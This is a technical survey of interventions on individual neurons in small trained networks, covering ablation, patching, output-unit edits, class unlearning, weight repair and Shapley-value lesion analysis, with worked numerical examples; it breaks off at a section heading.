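# Small Trained Networks as Testbeds for Interventions on Individual Neurons

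## Neurons, interventions and why small networks are used to test them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm changes those numbers repeatedly until the program's answers fit a set of examples. Nobody specifies how the finished network should reach its answers, and inspecting the numbers rarely makes the procedure clear. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that procedure, mostly by breaking networks into parts and studying them. An explanation of a large network can be convincing but wrong, and there is usually no known correct explanation to check it against. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite several explanations that looked sound and later turned out to be false.

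One response is to train networks with only a handful of internal neurons on data that researchers generate themselves. The researchers then delete, overwrite or rewire single neurons and check whether their explanation of the network predicts what happens. It is harder to establish whether the findings carry over to networks with many layers and hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Inside a network

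The simplest kind of network, the feed-forward network, passes numbers in one direction. It starts from an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A neuron (or unit) takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant, the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In small networks this function is usually ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation:

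hᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the vector of neuron i's incoming weights and bᵢ is its bias. Neurons between the input and the last layer are called hidden neurons. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The last layer consists of output units, one for each possible answer. Output unit k computes a raw score, its logit:

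zₖ = Σᵢ vᵢₖ hᵢ(x) + cₖ

where vᵢₖ is the weight from hidden neuron i to output unit k, and cₖ is another bias. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Only the differences between logits count: adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities exactly where they were.

An output unit is a neuron in the last layer, whereas the output vector of a hidden neuron is the list of weights vᵢ = (vᵢ₁, vᵢ₂, …) that connect that neuron to whatever comes next. Raising hᵢ by one changes the logits by exactly vᵢ. The term "output vector" comes from *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), which uses it for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

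A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each word or word fragment in a text. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are small feed-forward networks, process each position separately, and both add their results to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the output of an MLP layer as the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. So the same single-neuron edit makes sense in a toy network and in a language model. In a network with one hidden layer, the neuron's output vector is added directly to the logits, while in a transformer it is added to the residual stream, which many later layers take as input.

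### Watching and intervening

Recording a neuron's activation on many inputs and looking for a pattern often yields good hypotheses about what the neuron does, but it cannot show that the rest of the network uses the neuron in the way the pattern suggests. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. The paper instead uses a definition from the philosophy of science: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

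*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviews experiments on image classifiers in which researchers scored each neuron for class selectivity (how strongly it favours one class of image) and then removed it. Selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage this caused, and neurons with no clear preference were about as likely to matter as neurons with one.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are common. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading the features over shared neurons.

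### The interventions

In nearly every experiment on a single neuron, the experimenter runs the network on an input x, replaces the activation hᵢ(x) with some value r, and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

| Intervention | Replacement value r |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of hᵢ over a dataset |
| Resampling ablation | hᵢ(x′), with x′ drawn at random from the dataset |
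| Patching | hᵢ(x*), with x* an input the experimenter chooses |
| Clamping | a constant the experimenter chooses |
| Scaling | α · hᵢ(x), for some factor α |

The top three rows are forms of ablation, or lesioning, in which the new value carries no information about the current input. In a network with one hidden layer, all six interventions shift the logits by (r − hᵢ(x)) vᵢ, so their effects differ only by a multiplier. This formula no longer holds in networks with more layers, because the shift passes through further nonlinear functions, and the neurons there may switch on or off in response.

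Patching is the most selective of these tools. In Millière and Buckner's example, the experimenter runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the same sentence about Germany, replacing one component's activation with its stored value from the first run. If the probability of "Paris" rises, the component carries information that affects the choice between Paris and Berlin. Sharkey and colleagues caution that the comparison does not reveal information common to both sentences, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

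Clamping and scaling can increase a neuron's activation as well as switch it off. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) clamps neurons to the 1st or 99th percentile of their own recorded activations, which at least keeps each value within the neuron's normal range. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) multiplies one neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2 and tracks the probabilities of several answers as the factor changes.

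A weight edit, by contrast, is permanent and applies to every input. Changing the incoming weights wᵢ alters when the neuron becomes active, while changing the output vector vᵢ alters its effect on the rest of the network when it is active. Setting vᵢ to zero has the same effect on the rest of the network as zero ablation. Setting wᵢ to zero also has this effect if the bias bᵢ is set to zero too. Otherwise, the neuron's activation is fixed at ReLU(bᵢ), which may be well above zero.

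Because the edit persists, the experimenter can train the network further. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses ablation both with and without retraining. Zeroing weights and then retraining tests whether the network needs the neuron to learn a task, while ablation without retraining tests whether it needs the neuron to use what it has already learned.

### When the intervention misleads

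Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that ablating a neuron can worsen a network's performance in two ways. One is deletion, the loss of information about the input. The other, which they call spoofing, occurs when the replacement value itself carries false information or clashes with the rest of the network's activity in a way that never came up in training. Worse performance after an ablation therefore doesn't by itself show that the neuron held useful information.

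To separate the two, they search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component. Any harm beyond that minimum must be spoofing, because the better constant gives away no more about the input. They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the minimum came to 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. Most of what the common methods measured there was an artefact of the method. (The components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the percentages may not hold for single neurons.)

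Setting a component to zero is often not a neutral intervention. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component, and so can act as a strong signal. This objection is weaker for a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. But a value that is ordinary for one neuron can still be unusual in combination with its neighbours' values.

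Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r, a patched point can combine the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point. The patched point lies √2 · r from the centre, outside the disc, so the two values never occur together even though each is normal on its own. Given enough patches, the same happens for any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

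Whether this does harm depends on how the later neurons respond to the unusual input, and Grant and colleagues give a small example where it does. Three ReLU neurons take four numbers as input, and the network answers A if their activations sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0); class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron has weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and no bias, so its activation is zero on all four inputs. A standard way to push the network towards A is to add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an input from class B. Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) leaves the two neurons that normally produce the answer A at zero but raises the third to 0.5, so the network answers A. The experiment would look successful to anyone who checked only the answer, even though the network reached it through a neuron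 that is inactive on all the original inputs.

An experimenter can also make the opposite error. If several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them changes little, which may wrongly suggest that the job is unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem and a more basic limit, which is that ablation only tests removing a neuron from a network that was trained with it in place.

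### Why small networks and invented data

Most of this can be checked by brute force in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, the logical rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Ignoring the noise they added in training, the network has four possible inputs. Its six hidden neurons have 64 subsets, so 256 runs cover every lesion on every input. A language model with 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and even more triples.

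Small networks also take little compute to retrain. A neuron's role may be an accident of one network's random initialization, so researchers can train many networks and see how much the role varies. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used hundreds of models trained on synthetic language tasks with known rules.

Knowing the rule behind the data helps, but it does not determine how the network computes that rule. Méloux and colleagues listed the circuits in their XOR network, where a circuit is a subset of the network's components that is supposed to produce the behaviour. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 different ways. Full ground truth about a network's internal computation requires a stronger method, such as writing the weights by hand or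 compiling a known program into them. Sharkey and colleagues describe both methods, but a network built in either way has not learned its solution. For a trained network, the closest thing to ground truth is often a complete table of the effects of every lesion.

Using small networks trained on synthetic data sacrifices considerable realism. Natural data has structure at many scales. Birds, for example, divide into owls and finches, and finches divide again. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, observe that synthetic datasets typically lack this structure. They offer a method for generating data that has it, with every hidden variable known, so better synthetic data can narrow this gap. The lack of depth is harder to fix, because a network with one hidden layer has no later layers that could change their contribution after an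 ablation and partly restore the behaviour, an effect called self-repair.

A larger network can still be an unrealistic testbed. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Menon (2026) built 61 language models of about a billion parameters, each trained to show some odd behaviour, and tried interpretability methods on them. How well the methods worked depended strongly on how the models had acquired the behaviour, and more realistic training often made the models harder to interpret. Networks trained to be studied may therefore be unusually easy to study. Méloux and colleagues grant that their findings might not apply to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problems to vanish with scale has to show it. That seems right, and the same burden falls on anyone who expects good results from small networks to hold in large ones.

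### What counts as transfer

A result from a small network transfers to a large one if the same intervention has the same kind of effect in both, when measured comparably and checked against a random-neuron control. If nobody has run that experiment on the large network, we don't yet know whether the result transfers, and the lack of a test doesn't count as a failure.

"The same kind of effect" can mean several things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another: by function, by position, by when it appears in training, by its relations to other components, and by its geometry in the space of weights or activations. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous word in four sizes of one model family, with nine training runs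 each. The heads appeared at about the same stage of training across sizes and runs, but their positions varied considerably more. For neuron edits, a match in function is the sensible minimum, because there is no reason to expect neuron 3 of a toy network to have a counterpart at a particular position in a language model.

The intervention has to match because zeroing a component and replacing it with its mean can produce very different results, as Li and Janson's figures show. The measure matters just as much. In the image classifiers, selectivity was barely related to the drop in overall accuracy but correlated weakly (about −0.22) with the largest drop for any single class.

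Removing neurons tends to do some damage whichever neurons they are, so these experiments need a control in which random neurons are removed. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off 5,228 neurons it had linked to grammar, about 1.1% of the model's total, changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time. Switching off the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it about 3.6% of the time, so the effect depends on which neurons are removed. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in a trained ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, removing the class-selective neurons hurt accuracy less than removing random ones. Without that comparison, the loss of accuracy would have seemed to prove that the class-selective neurons were important.

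The random neurons should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones, because the damage from intervening on them can depend on the layer, as *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) accordingly matches the number of neurons in each layer. In a language model, such a control is always a sample, and sometimes a small one. The crosslinguistic study drew five random sets. A network with six hidden neurons has only 20 possible sets of three, so the experimenter can test them all.

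## What editing an output unit does: a worked example

An output unit is the easiest part of a network to edit. Only the softmax comes after it, so we can calculate the effect of any change with a few lines of arithmetic. The same arithmetic shows that an edit can stop a network from giving an answer without changing the earlier computation that led to it.

Take a network with two neurons in its last hidden layer and three output units, A, B and C. Write h for the list of hidden activations and wₖ for the list of weights arriving at output unit k. The logit of unit k is then

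zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

This is the earlier formula for a logit, with the weights grouped by output unit. Suppose A has weights (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1), with no biases, and some input produces h = (2, 1). The logits are 2, 1 and 3, so the network outputs C.

| Edit | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 3 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 |
| Remove unit C | 2, 1, none | 0.73, 0.27, none |
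| Set C's logit to zero | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Lower C's bias by 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| Zero the first hidden neuron | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |

### The four edits

Removing unit C takes its term out of the softmax, which leaves probabilities of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. Both probabilities grow by the same factor, 1/(1 − p), where p is C's probability before the edit, so A is still 2.7 times as likely as B.

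"Zeroing the output" could also mean setting C's logit to zero, which is a different edit. A logit of zero still contributes e⁰ = 1 to the softmax denominator, so C keeps a probability of 0.09. That probability depends on the arbitrary offset shared by the logits. Subtracting 5 from all three biases leaves the original probabilities unchanged but makes the logits −3, −4 and −2. Setting C's logit to zero then raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.94.

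Lowering C's bias by 2 multiplies the odds of C against the other answers by e⁻², about 0.135, on every input. Here, C's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.21. On an input with h = (5, 5), it falls only from 0.99 to 0.91, and the network still answers C. In this network, C's original lead over its closest rival equals the smaller of the two activations, so the network still answers C after the edit wherever both activations exceed 2. A large enough negative bias suppresses C on any realistic input, which in practice amounts to removing it.

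Zeroing the first hidden neuron changes the logits by −2 times its output vector, (1, 0, 1). The logits for A and C each fall by 2 while B's stays the same, so B's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.42. An edit to a hidden neuron can rarely change only one answer's logit, because hidden neurons usually connect to every output unit. In the small digit classifier from ml4a's online tutorial *Looking inside neural nets*, each of the ten hidden neurons feeds all ten outputs.

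The algebra is the same whether the activations h = (2, 1) come from one layer or a hundred, so we can't learn anything about those layers from the result of an output edit.

### What is left after the class has gone

Removing C does not change how either hidden neuron responds to any input. In this example, C's score can also be recovered by adding the remaining logits, 2 and 1, to get 3, because C's weights are the sum of A's and B's. (The probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 are not enough, because they reveal only the difference between the logits.) Real classifiers often have more hidden neurons than classes, and the missing score need not be a combination of the others. But h is unchanged in every case, so it still contains the information from which the network computed C's score.

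We can test whether the hidden layer still carries information about C by freezing every layer up to h, recording h on labelled inputs that include class C, and fitting a linear probe, which is a new set of weights and biases for the output layer alone. If the probe recognises C, the information is still there in a form that a single output unit can use. In the example, the probe succeeds easily because the old weights (1, 1) still work.

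Outputs alone cannot settle the question. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that two classifiers can agree on the output for every training example and still differ in their last hidden layers. In a variation on the example, the input is a pair of non-negative numbers (x₁, x₂), which the two hidden neurons copy. A second network has the hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the first connected to A and the second to B, and has no output C. The difference between its logits is x₁ − x₂, just as in the original network after the removal of C, so the two networks give the same probabilities on every input. But the second network has the hidden activations (1, 0) for both (2, 1) and (1, 0), so no readout from its hidden layer can tell those inputs apart, while a readout from the original network can do so by checking whether both neurons are active.

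### Masking a class in a deep classifier

Researchers who study class unlearning try to make a trained classifier behave as if it had never seen one of its classes, for example because a privacy law requires deleting the data. They usually compare the result with a network retrained from scratch without that class.

In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) compared a simple edit to one output unit with three methods that also weaken weights in earlier layers. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on three versions of a standard set of small colour photographs, with 10, 20 and 100 classes. Their simple edit, the "logit mask", sets the output unit's weights to zero and its bias to −10,000. (Zeroing the weights alone would leave the logit at the bias, which causes the problem described above.) They scored each method by how far its accuracy differed from the retrained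 network's, adding the gap on the remaining classes to the gap on the forgotten class. The mask's total gaps on the three datasets were 0.09, 0.25 and 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.08, 0.24 and 0.38 for the best of the other three methods. By this measure, the mask does about as well as methods that also edit earlier layers.

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that updating only the last layer works about as well as updating the whole network. When they deleted one of ten classes, every last-layer version cut accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less and kept 93.1% to 94.5% accuracy on the other nine. The whole-network versions kept 91.4% to 94.3%, and one of them still recognised the deleted class 48% of the time. The last-layer versions did less well in some other settings. With 100 classes, for instance, some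 still recognised a single deleted class up to 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also explain how a method that can change every layer can end up doing little more than an output edit. In a well-trained classifier, the hidden activations for a class cluster around their average, and the weights of its output unit point in the same direction as that average. They prove that, if the activations stay fixed, one common method reverses the direction of the deleted class's weights. In the three-class example, this would change C's weights from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). C's logit would fall to −3 and its probability to 0.005, while h would stay at (2, 1). When they tracked another method step by step, accuracy on the deleted class collapsed within the first few updates, but a linear probe continued to recognise the class almost as well as before.

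### Reading the probe

After that method had finished, the probe still recognised the deleted class 92.5% of the time, against 94.0% in the original network. This does not by itself show that the network retained information about the class, because the same probe scored 77.4% when Gao and colleagues ran it on a network retrained without the class. With 100 classes, the probe scored higher on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%).

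The small example shows why this can happen. A network trained only on A and B may well develop the same two hidden neurons, because it needs them to tell A from B. An input of class C then switches on both, so a probe can identify it even though the network never saw that class. A high probe score therefore shows that the hidden layer can support the class, not that it retains something learned from examples of it. Evidence of retention comes from the gap between the edited network's score and the retrained network's. Muizz and colleagues found only a small gap on the ten-class dataset, where their probe scored 0.992 after the mask and 0.977 after retraining, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

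The gap is much clearer when more classes are deleted at once. Gao and colleagues deleted 20 of the 200 classes in a larger image dataset from a 50-layer network. The probe's accuracy on the deleted classes was 66% in the original network, between 55% and 64% after the unlearning methods, and 30% in the retrained network. The unlearning methods therefore left in place most of what the network had learned specifically about those classes.

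Yong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a probe. They compared networks' hidden activations on images of the deleted class, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. Separately retrained networks scored 0.80 against one another on average, and the original network scored 0.58 against them. After unlearning with a method called SCRUB, the network scored 0.52. SCRUB had cut accuracy on the class to zero, as retraining would, but it left the hidden layer slightly less similar to those of the retrained networks than it had been before.

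Some methods do change what the hidden layer carries. Gao and colleagues tied each output unit's weights to the average activations of its class, so that a method could no longer succeed by turning the weights round. With this constraint, one method brought the probe down to 31% on the ten-class dataset, far below the retrained network's 77%. Its outputs still named the deleted class 13% of the time, though, and under the same constraint another method hardly forgot at all, with 81% accuracy on the class. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) reports a method that edits the hidden features themselves and keeps new probes near zero, where the same probes recover the class from a retrained network. So it is possible to erase a class from the last hidden layer, but it is a separate task from suppressing the output. (Whether the class comes back when training resumes is another question, and a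 later section takes it up.)

### Where the deleted class's inputs go

Another difference is that retraining without C can change the ratio between A and B, whereas masking C can't. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) show in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* that, for an example of the missing class, a retrained network favours the most similar remaining class by more than simple rescaling predicts. They trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from a network's truck logit alone, then tested it on automobiles. When the network had been trained without automobiles, the classifier labelled 90% of them as trucks. After two popular unlearning methods, it labelled only 7% and 10% as trucks, so an outsider could tell that the network had once been trained on automobiles.

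But a deeper edit doesn't necessarily match retraining more closely on this measure. On the ten-class photographs, Muizz and colleagues' mask gave 62% of the deleted class's images the same answer as the retrained network did. Their own method, which edits the last block of layers as well as the output weights, did so for 31%.

*Deep Unlearning* (2023) includes a small synthetic example whose class boundaries can be plotted. A five-layer network classifies points from four clouds centred on the corners of a square. After the edit, the deleted class's region went to the nearest remaining classes, much as it did after retraining. This is encouraging for the method, but the square is an easy test because each corner has two equally close neighbours, which leaves little room for the lopsided shift seen with automobiles and trucks. The similar boundaries also show only that the edited and retrained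 networks produce similar outputs.

The distinction matters when something other than the output layer uses h. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes repairs to models of particle jets that reacted too strongly to one extra low-energy photon. One kind of weight edit fixed the classifier's outputs at every model size. But a generator attached to the same internal representation still reacted as strongly as before in two of three runs on the medium model and one of three on the large one.

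### Repairing a mistake in the last layer

Researchers also edit output weights to correct individual errors. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, 2020) look for the smallest change to the weights that gives a chosen input a chosen label. If only the output layer may change, h is fixed, so every logit is a weighted sum of the unknown weights and "A must score at least as high as C" is a linear inequality. A standard linear-programming solver can then find the edit that minimizes the largest change to any weight.

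The example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The input (3, 4) gives hidden activations h = (0, 2) and logits of −2 and 2. Changing two output weights by 1 each brings both logits to zero, and a slightly larger change would break the tie. The first hidden neuron is inactive on this input, so changing its output weights would not affect the logits.

If the unknown weights are in an earlier layer, their effect on the output passes through ReLU functions, so the solver also has to determine which neurons are active. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) likewise solves a smooth quadratic problem for the last layer and adds on-or-off variables for every earlier layer. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) keeps the problem linear even in earlier layers, but it requires a modified kind of network that holds the pattern of active neurons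 fixed while the weights change.

Even the smallest edit to an output weight has side effects, because it applies to every input that activates the hidden neuron connected to that weight. Suppose the correct answer for h = (2, 1) in the three-class example is A, which trails C by 1. The edit with the smallest total change raises only the weight from the first hidden neuron to A, by 0.5. The edit with the smallest maximum change moves four weights by 1/6 each, raising both of A's and lowering both of C's. Both edits also make the network answer A on every other input where the first neuron is more than twice as active as the second. The four-weight edit does further damage by switching the answer to B wherever the second neuron is more than five times as active as the first.

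Goldberger and colleagues saw this on a larger scale in a digit classifier with 150 hidden neurons. Its makers had trained it to give 100 odd images secret labels as a mark of ownership, and the edits were meant to undo those labels one at a time. In the case they illustrate, the edit with the smallest total change altered one weight, and the edit with the smallest maximum change altered nearly all 1,500. On average over the 100 images, these edits cut accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to 94% when they minimised the total change and to 87% when they minimised the maximum. The worst of the edits that minimised the total cut accuracy to 56%. In one trial, an edit meant to undo five of the secret labels at once undid 80.

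In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) describe a tiny network that needs both a hidden-layer edit and a last-layer edit. The network misclassifies one input because a hidden neuron is on when it should be off, and changing one hidden-layer weight from −1.5 to −1.9 corrects this. Another misclassified input already produces the right pattern of active neurons, so the fix has to come from the last layer. Usman and colleagues consider last-layer repair easier but warn that it may generalise poorly.

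Editing earlier layers can bring only a tiny gain in accuracy. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) ran 2,000 repairs on a digit classifier with six hidden layers, each correcting a single error. Average accuracy afterwards was 93.97% when they edited two layers and 93.94% when they edited only the last. They call the two-layer results superior, though the difference is only 0.03 points. The choice of layer affected repairs much more in the 18-layer image classifier of *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), and no fixed choice is guaranteed to be best.

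When the damage is confined to the end of the network, the correction can sometimes be computed without any data. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the last two layers of a classifier of 12 breeds were trained further on mislabeled photographs. The AI model Astra wrote repair programs using the damaged weights and a description of the faulty training, but no photographs. Together, the programs repaired 9, 10, 5, 8 and 3 of ten networks at five levels of damage.

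### When effects add up

The logits are weighted sums over the last hidden layer, so the effects of editing several neurons there add up exactly. In the three-class example, zeroing the first neuron changes the logits by (−2, 0, −2), zeroing the second changes them by (0, −1, −1), and zeroing both changes them by the sum, (−2, −1, −3). The changes in probability don't add up this way because the softmax is not linear. The probability of C falls by 0.24 when the first neuron is zeroed and by 0.20 when the second is, but by 0.33 rather than 0.44 when both are. Adding up the effects of single lesions therefore requires measuring them in logits.

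This additivity holds in a network of any depth, provided the output layer takes the edited neurons' values directly. ResNet-18's output layer does this, taking the average of each of the last block's channels over the image. The transformer that Muizz and colleagues tested only approximately meets this condition, because a final normalisation step rescales the whole residual stream by an amount that depends on all its contents.

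The rule breaks when another layer of ReLU neurons sits between the edit and the output, because the separate effects can then add up to more or less than the joint effect. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2). With h = (2, 1), its activation is 1. Zeroing either input, or both, takes it to 0, so the separate losses add up to 2, but the joint loss is only 1. Now suppose a pair of later neurons computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which equals 1 whenever the inputs total at least 1. Zeroing either input alone leaves the result at 1, but zeroing both takes it to 0, so only the joint edit shows that each neuron can compensate for the loss of the other.

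## Lesioning every combination of units in a very small network

An experimenter who can lesion every combination of neurons can detect the redundancy that single lesions miss. Two neurons are enough to show how.

### Redundant pairs and cooperating pairs

The function v(S) gives the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S are intact, with 1 for a network that works and 0 for one that fails. If either of two neurons suffices, as in a logical OR, lesioning one has no effect and lesioning both reduces performance to 0. If the network needs both, as in a logical AND, lesioning either one reduces performance to 0.

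The Shapley value, which economists use to divide a joint profit fairly, reduces such a table to one number per neuron. It is the performance a neuron adds when all neurons start out lesioned and are restored one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. In the OR pair, the neuron restored first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. The AND pair reverses this. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so it has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both cases.

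The interaction term measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate ones:

I = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

where v(∅) is the performance with both neurons lesioned. For the OR pair this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the AND pair 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

| How the pair works | Damage from losing either one | Damage from losing both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
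| Either suffices (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Both needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| Each does half the work | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Each cancels the other | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

An example of the last row is a pair of neurons that add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, enough to change the answer, but removing both has no effect because their contributions cancel.

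Single lesions make the OR pair appear to do nothing. The Shapley values are the same in the top three rows, and they are zero for the cancelling pair even though lesioning either neuron breaks the network. The interaction term has a different value in each of the four rows, but it is also 0 for two neurons that do nothing, so it can't show on its own whether a neuron matters.

For a pair of neurons, the Shapley value and the interaction term both combine the same two quantities. Lesioning neuron 1 in an intact network lowers v by v(1, 2) − v(2), and restoring it to a network that has lost both neurons raises v by v(1) − v(∅). Neuron 1's Shapley value is the average of this drop and this gain, and the interaction term is the drop minus the gain. Lesioning only single neurons gives the drop but not the gain, so it cannot determine either measure. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language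 Models* (2025) proves a matching result for patching. Overwriting parts of a normal run with values from a corrupted input recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and copying normal values into a corrupted run does the reverse. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual patching score equals the gain plus an interaction term, with the rest of the network in place of neuron 2.

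Researchers encountered this problem long before language models. Mozer and Smolensky's skeletonization (1989) shrank networks by removing the units whose loss would raise the error least. Both neurons of an OR pair rank at the bottom by this measure, so anyone pruning this way must score the remaining units again after each removal. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that understanding even simple neuronal systems requires lesioning several neurons at once. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, then used the Shapley value to divide credit among the units. Early versions of the method needed the network's performance under every combination of lesions, or at least an approximation of it, according to *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller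 analysis via the Shapley value*.

Lesioning pairs isn't always enough either. If any one of three neurons suffices, the network still works after every single and pair lesion, and only the triple lesion shows that the network needs at least one of them. A group of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, so twelve neurons have 4,096 and 24 have 16.8 million. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons in pretrained language models.

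*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one part of a network at a time can miss. In an idealised case where the parts connect through weighted sums and the output is a cubic function of the patched parts, this method misses 30.0% of the possible terms with two patched parts and 71.4% with five. These percentages match the share of terms that contain more than one variable, which is 3 of 10 (xy, x²y and xy²) for a cubic in two variables and 40 of 56 for a cubic in five.

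Large networks also have interactions of this kind, at least between attention heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the damage from patching a group equals the sum of its members' individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more members. In GPT-2 small, on the recipient-finding task that Li and Janson also used, overwriting all 144 heads lowered the model's score by 3.68, less than the drop of about 4.7 from overwriting only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

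In the same paper, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between single components and the rest of the network in 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero throughout. The compiler stores each variable separately, so the effects mostly add up. A method that works on compiled networks may therefore never have been tested on an OR pair.

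### Duplicate neurons in a trained XOR network

XOR makes a good test because no single ReLU neuron can compute it. One solution uses the hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and answers "true" when h₁ − 2h₂ exceeds 0.5. The intact network gets all four inputs right. Without h₂ it gets three right, because it answers "true" when both inputs are 1. Without h₁, or without either neuron, it always answers "false" and gets two right. The Shapley values for accuracy are therefore 3/8 for h₁ and 1/8 for h₂, with an interaction of +1/4. Real lesion tables tend to look similar, with partial scores and a failed network that is still right half the time.

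In one informal experiment, researchers trained 20 XOR networks with three hidden neurons each. In about 70% of them, they could remove a hidden neuron without changing any answer. In at least one of the others, two hidden neurons computed the same logical function, and each supplied half of the weight reaching the output. Deleting one of them broke the classification, but doubling the other's outgoing weight restored it.

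These duplicates look like an AND pair in the lesion test, since removing either one makes the network fail. Yet they carry the same information, which most people would call redundancy. The network needs both because of the output's threshold. Suppose it answers "true" when u(h₁ + h₂) exceeds 1.5, where h₁ and h₂ are always equal and take the values 0 and 1. With u = 1, one neuron contributes at most 1, so the network needs both. With u = 2, one neuron can contribute 2, so either suffices. The neurons compute the same thing in both cases, and only the strength of their connections to the output differs.

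The interaction measured in logits is zero at either strength, as it is for any neurons in the last hidden layer. The AND and OR patterns appear only when the experimenter scores answers as right or wrong. So it helps to try the doubling edit before concluding that two neurons do different jobs. Doubling wouldn't fix the earlier solution, because with h₂ removed, doubling h₁ still gives "true" when both inputs are 1.

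### Counting the explanations of one network

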